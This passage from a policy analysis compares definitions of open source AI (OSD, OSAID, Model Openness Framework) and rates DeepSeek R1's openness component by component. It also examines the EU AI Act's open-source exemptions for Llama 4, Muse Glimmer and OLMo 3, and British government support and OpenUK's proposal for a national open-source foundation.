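OpenUK (2025) suggests three grades for Brock's component-by-component approach: closed, partially open and fully open. Existing definitions and licences would still cover the parts they were made for. Brock would add new ones, such as an "Open Model Definition", only to fill gaps. She told FOSS Force that careful users already ask for a list of a system's components, as they do for software.

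Brock points to a 2024 assessment by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University in the Netherlands. They examined more than 45 text and image generators whose makers mostly described them as open, and rated 14 elements of each as open, partial or closed. They found that many were open-weight at best and that many companies withheld information about their training data. OLMo and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM, ranked near the top for openness, and Meta's Llama models ranked near the bottom.

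DeepSeek's R1 came out after that survey, but the same elements can be applied to it:

| Element | DeepSeek R1 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Code to run it, but no complete training pipeline | Partial |
| Base model's data | Withheld | Closed |
| Base model's weights | Downloadable, but first released with a list of forbidden uses | Partial |
| Fine-tuning data | Withheld | Closed |
| Fine-tuned weights | Downloadable | Open |
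| Licence | MIT | Open |
| Code documentation | Mainly instructions for running the model | Partial |
| Architecture | Described in detail | Open |
| Preprint | Available | Open |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Published in *Nature* in 2025 | Open |
| Model card | Covers results and use, but says little about data | Partial |
| Datasheet | None | Closed |
| Software package | Runs in other developers' open tools | Partial |
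| API | Available to anyone who registers and pays | Partial |

That makes five open, six partial and three closed. Some marks are debatable, such as the one for the base model's weights. Still, a developer can see from the table that R1 is safe to adapt and sell, and a researcher can see that its training data are unavailable. Applying the OSAID shows only that R1 fails. But a civil servant cannot tell from the table whether R1 belongs in a programme reserved for open source AI. Adding up the marks would not help, because a published paper would count for as much as the training data.

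The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework partly solves this. It groups 17 components into three classes. The lowest requires the architecture, final weights and basic documentation, the middle adds the training code and other tools, and the highest adds the training data. A civil servant who picked a class would again be using a threshold.

The foundation also wrote OpenMDW, a permissive licence for models, data and weights. A software licence like MIT does not mention the database rights that may cover a dataset. OpenMDW grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, for any purpose, and makes no claim on the model's outputs. Users must pass on the licence and any notices of origin, and they lose their rights if they sue over the materials, for instance by alleging that the model infringes their patents. The licence covers only what the developer releases,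 so a model under OpenMDW may still come without its data.

International bodies are divided on whether to keep the term "open source" for AI. The OECD argued in a 2025 primer for policymakers that the term comes from software and does not fully capture the complexities of AI, which is close to Brock's view. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed initiative that keeps a register of open technologies, applies a stricter test than the OSI's. It lists an AI system only if the training data is under an open licence, as OpenUK reported from Delhi. It accepts that some data should stay private, but does not list systems trained on such data. The alliance nevertheless endorsed the OSAID, presumably as a minimum to which it could add its own rule.

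### The "year of the ontology"

In February 2026, after hearing speakers in Delhi use "open source", "open weights" and "public good" in conflicting ways, OpenUK suggested that 2026 might become the "year of the ontology". It used "ontology" to mean an agreed set of terms. It wrote that policy discussions could not succeed while people talked at cross purposes.

This sounds much like the OSI's reason for writing the OSAID. OpenUK could answer that it wants people to respect existing definitions, and that consensus has to come from the communities concerned. The Sarvam episode supports that answer, since the OSD was enough to show that a non-commercial licence is not open source.

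The answer is weaker for "open weights", which has no established definition. OpenUK uses the term to criticise others, so somebody will have to define it, and Brock's own Open Model Definition would be a new definition too. She has not said who should write it or how much agreement it would need. The OSI spent more than two years consulting people, and she still thought it lacked the community's consent. Her objection to the OSAID is consistent with wanting agreed terms, but she would also struggle to get that level of consent for her own proposals.

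The G7 paper comes closest so far to the vocabulary OpenUK asked for, but two of its four tiers are called "Open Source AI", a term that Brock says OpenUK avoids wherever possible.

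## Open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act and British policy

For years, wrongly calling a model open source did not change a company's legal duties. Brock told ITPro in May 2025 that EU law had changed this. Regulators now used the term "as the basis of exceptions to liability in AI" and of exceptions to the standards AI must meet, she said, so openwashing had become a problem for society as well as for programmers.

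She is right that the term now has legal effects, though the EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers mainly from paperwork. A separate law, the Product Liability Directive, covers liability for harm. Its new version applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

### What the AI Act exempts

The Act treats AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants, separately from the general-purpose models inside them. It has an open-source exemption for each.

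Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices, or carry transparency duties, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. The exemption has limited effect because the Act imposes almost all its duties on those three groups. It gives no relief to an open-source program for screening job applicants, and little to an open-source spam filter, which would have few duties anyway.

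Articles 53(2) and 54(6) matter more to companies like Meta and DeepSeek. They cover general-purpose models. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models with about a billion parameters typically take that much computation to train, so nearly every well-known language model qualifies.

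| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
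| Safety evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The copyright policy must include a way to find and respect publishers' opt-outs from data mining. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that open-source developers must still have this policy and provide a training-data summary because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data went into a model or how the developer complied with copyright law.

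The guidelines give two reasons for the exemptions, both from the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble). The first is that open models contribute to research and economic growth. The second is that a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already been fairly transparent. Neither reason has much bearing on whether a very capable model is safe, since people can still use published weights in a cyberattack.

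Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act denies the open-source exemption to models with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, so that model would probably not be exempt even if it were released under the MIT License.

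### How the Commission reads the licence test

The Act does not refer to the OSD or the OSAID. Recital 102 describes a licence under which people can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the model. In its guidelines the Commission gives examples of terms that would disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use
- bans on passing the model on
- extra licensing once a user count exceeds a threshold
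- separate commercial licences for particular uses

The Commission's example of a user threshold fits Llama closely. Meta could point out that its clause counts users only at the release date, but the Commission also says that anyone interested must be able to obtain the model freely. It allows security checks on who is downloading a model, provided the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Llama 4's exclusion of EU developers would be hard to defend on that basis.

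A developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model. The Commission counts it as charging if businesses must pay for a model that academics get free, or if people can use the model only on the developer's website, alongside advertisements. It also counts collecting users' personal data as charging, unless the data serve only to keep the model secure. Developers may still sell optional support or premium tools. Muse Spark Open would probably not meet this condition, since it is not free for everyone.

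The Commission is more lenient than the OSI on safety terms. It says a licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but may reasonably restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. BLOOM's licence, for example, forbids a list of uses, which violates point 6 of the OSD but might satisfy the Commission.

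The guidelines are not entirely consistent on this. A few paragraphs earlier, they say a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" except requirements to give attribution and keep the same terms for later versions. A developer who wants to forbid dangerous uses can't be sure which passage would prevail. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

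Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, models on the market before August 2025, which include Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. In May 2026, the EU institutions agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. OpenUK thinks it is unclear whether the Act will be enforced at all.

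### Three models, three tests

The differences between the tests are clearest in actual models. Muse Glimmer has open weights but undisclosed training data. OLMo 3 comes with its data, code and weights, and ranks near the top of the European Open Source AI Index.

| Model | OSD | OSAID | AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Fails: restricts users and uses | Fails: restricts use, and lacks the training code and data information | No: user threshold and EU exclusion |
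| Muse Glimmer | Licence passes, but it is unclear whether weights alone are the source | Fails: lacks the training code and data information | Probably yes |
| OLMo 3 | Passes | Should pass, as an earlier OLMo did in 2024 | Yes |

The verdicts on the AI Act are based on the Commission's guidelines and are not official decisions. The verdict on Glimmer is also based on the assumption that its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, so Meta would have needed to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Meta reported about 40 trillion for the Llama 4 model with the most training text.

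Llama 4 fails all three tests and OLMo 3 passes them. The results for Glimmer differ because the Act requires a developer to publish a summary of its training data, following an official template, but not to release the data or describe them in the detail that the OSAID requires. A newspaper may learn from a summary whether its website was a major source, but nobody could rebuild the model from it.

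The European Commission's guidelines weaken the OSI's claim that regulators need the OSAID. The OSI was right that lawmakers need a threshold for the open-source exemption, since the Commission had to devote several pages to setting one. But the Commission set it almost nine months after the OSAID came out, and used its own criteria. It could hardly have required the information about training data that the OSAID requires, because Article 53(2) itself lists what a developer must publish, and a stricter rule would need an amendment.

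There is still a good argument for such an amendment. The Act exempts open-source developers from providing technical documentation of the training process, data, computing power and energy used. It excuses Meta from documenting these for Glimmer on the grounds that open models are transparent, although weights and instructions for use reveal very little about any of this. A developer that met the OSAID would already have published much more of this information. But hardly any leading model would qualify under the amendment, so the exemption would do little to encourage open releases.

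The Act fits Brock's approach better. It has separate requirements for the licence, weights, architecture and usage information, and covers training data under a separate duty. It also limits what a company can gain by openwashing, because Meta's description of Llama as open source does not affect whether the licence qualifies. If a company relied on its own label and did not prepare the required documentation, a small firm building a medical product on the company's model would lack information it needs for its own compliance, at least until the Commission intervened.

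Public procurement may soon give companies a stronger reason to claim the open-source label. The Commission published an open source strategy in June 2026. In an essay for OpenUK's July report, Sachiko Muto, who chairs OpenForum Europe, calls it the most serious in nearly 20 years but notes that it is non-binding. A real preference for open source would have to come from a revised procurement directive. Several countries already tell officials to choose open source unless there is good reason not to, but Muto says officials usually find a reason.

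### What Britain attaches to the term

Many governments promote open source AI without giving the term legal force. In February 2026, 89 countries and organisations, including the US and China, supported the Delhi summit's declaration, but it is non-binding. India did more by funding Sarvam. A few weeks after the summit, Sarvam released its two models under Apache 2.0, which removed the commercial restriction that OpenUK had criticised.

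Britain has no general AI law from which open models could be exempt. The government announced an AI bill in 2024, but it had not appeared by July 2026. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI in their sectors. Copyright is the more pressing legal question for open developers. After several consultations, ministers have not decided whether companies may train models on public data without permission. OpenUK complains that the government treats the issue as a dispute between the creative industries and AI companies, and overlooks the researchers and open source developers who also train models.

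British ministers support what they call open-source AI with publicity, computing time and some access to government. On 10 February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pledged that "Britain will be the home of global open source AI talent", according to the official text, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* (2026). Others have since misquoted him. In OpenUK's *Making the UK the Home of Open Source* (2026), Brock quotes him as saying "home of open source AI", without "talent". The missing word matters because a country can attract talented developers without deciding which models count as open source. Narayan's examples included Inspect, the AI Security Institute's tool for testing models, which is ordinary software and needs no new definition of open source.

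In June Narayan announced the Open-Source AI Builder Fund, which offers 160,000 hours of processing time on the government's AI chips, worth over £500,000. *Open Source AI Builder Pack* (Alford, 2026) explains that only teams from a hackathon run with the chipmaker NVIDIA can apply and that each project gets 10,000 to 20,000 hours, enough for eight to 16 projects. The total is about 6% of the hours DeepSeek reported for the final training run of V3, so the fund suits adapting models more than training large ones. One winning team's project, for instance, helps Londoners find the nearest library or toilet.

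Neither announcement of the fund defines open source or names an acceptable licence. The UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) describes open source as something "built by communities of developers working together", which covers how people work but not what others may do with the result. The announcements don't settle whether a project would count if a team published its own code under the MIT License but ran it on Llama. This may not matter much with so little money involved, but a larger fund would need a rule for such cases.

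The government's Open-Source Fellowship raises the same question. It brings university researchers into the government's in-house AI team to build tools for public services, including education and policing. Narayan said the government runs fellowships with Meta and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. OpenUK adds that Meta pays for ten fellows and that they work on Llama.

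If so, Meta is funding a government programme called "Open-Source" whose fellows use a model that OpenUK says is not open source. The name may still be accurate, since the tools can be open source even when the model is not. But OpenUK criticised Sarvam and the Indian press over a similar confusion, yet it cites the fellowship as evidence of the minister's support for open source while calling Llama "open innovation".

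### OpenUK's request for a British foundation

According to an OpenUK newsletter (2026), the June package disappointed Brock because it would not build what Britain needs to lead. Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister soon afterwards, on 22 June (Chatham House, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, 2026), and Andy Burnham succeeded him in July. The new government broke up the department responsible for AI and gave the AI minister a seat in Cabinet. OpenUK published its report three days later, on 23 July.

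OpenUK asked the new government for a national open-source foundation, which Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation* compared to the American one. Brock described it as a technical base run by experts, "not a lab or a policy shop". She also advised against spending public money on new large models. She thinks Britain has better prospects in agents, developer tools and other software around models, where it already has successful projects.

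OpenUK had set out the plan in March, in proposals to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. The foundation would host code, standards and datasets that Britain has paid for, train people, and distribute money to open source projects at home and abroad. Public, corporate and philanthropic money would fund it at first, and later it would also take a share of the revenue of companies it had helped to start. OpenUK wants the government to set aside 20% of its innovation investment to maintain software and support the people who write it.

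Its main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Two engineers in London created MCP, and a new US foundation under the Linux Foundation now hosts it. OpenUK argues that Britain keeps producing such inventions for others to manage and profit from. This argument gained force in June, when the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models to US citizens, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide.

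The example is weaker than it looks because the two engineers worked for Anthropic, an American company that could have chosen a US foundation even if a British one had existed. A British foundation also could not reserve the benefits of open source software for Britain, as Brock herself warns governments. It could give British developers more say over a project's direction and a local source of money and legal help. Those are worthwhile aims, but OpenUK's proposals do not include an estimate of their cost.

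There is little independent evidence that OpenUK has influenced policy. OpenUK says UKRI commissioned its advice, and BetaNews' *OpenUK and UKRI collaborate on sustainable open source software* based its report of the collaboration on OpenUK's announcement. Journalists use its research. ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI* cited its count of more than 38,000 British developers contributing to open source in early 2026. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, agreed to host its awards at the House of Commons that November. This suggests that OpenUK has access to officials and politicians, but doesn't show that it has changed their decisions.

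Narayan made his pledge eight days after Lwin (2026) complained on OpenUK's website, in *UK's Going for Gold on AI*, that political leaders "largely ignored" the country's open source community. The timing is weak evidence that the complaint prompted the pledge, and neither the speech nor the June announcement mentions OpenUK. The government has gone against OpenUK's advice on large models. OpenUK reports that ministers have announced an investment in a British frontier model, and that a founding team member at Cosine, the company backing the project, has indicated that the model will not be open source.
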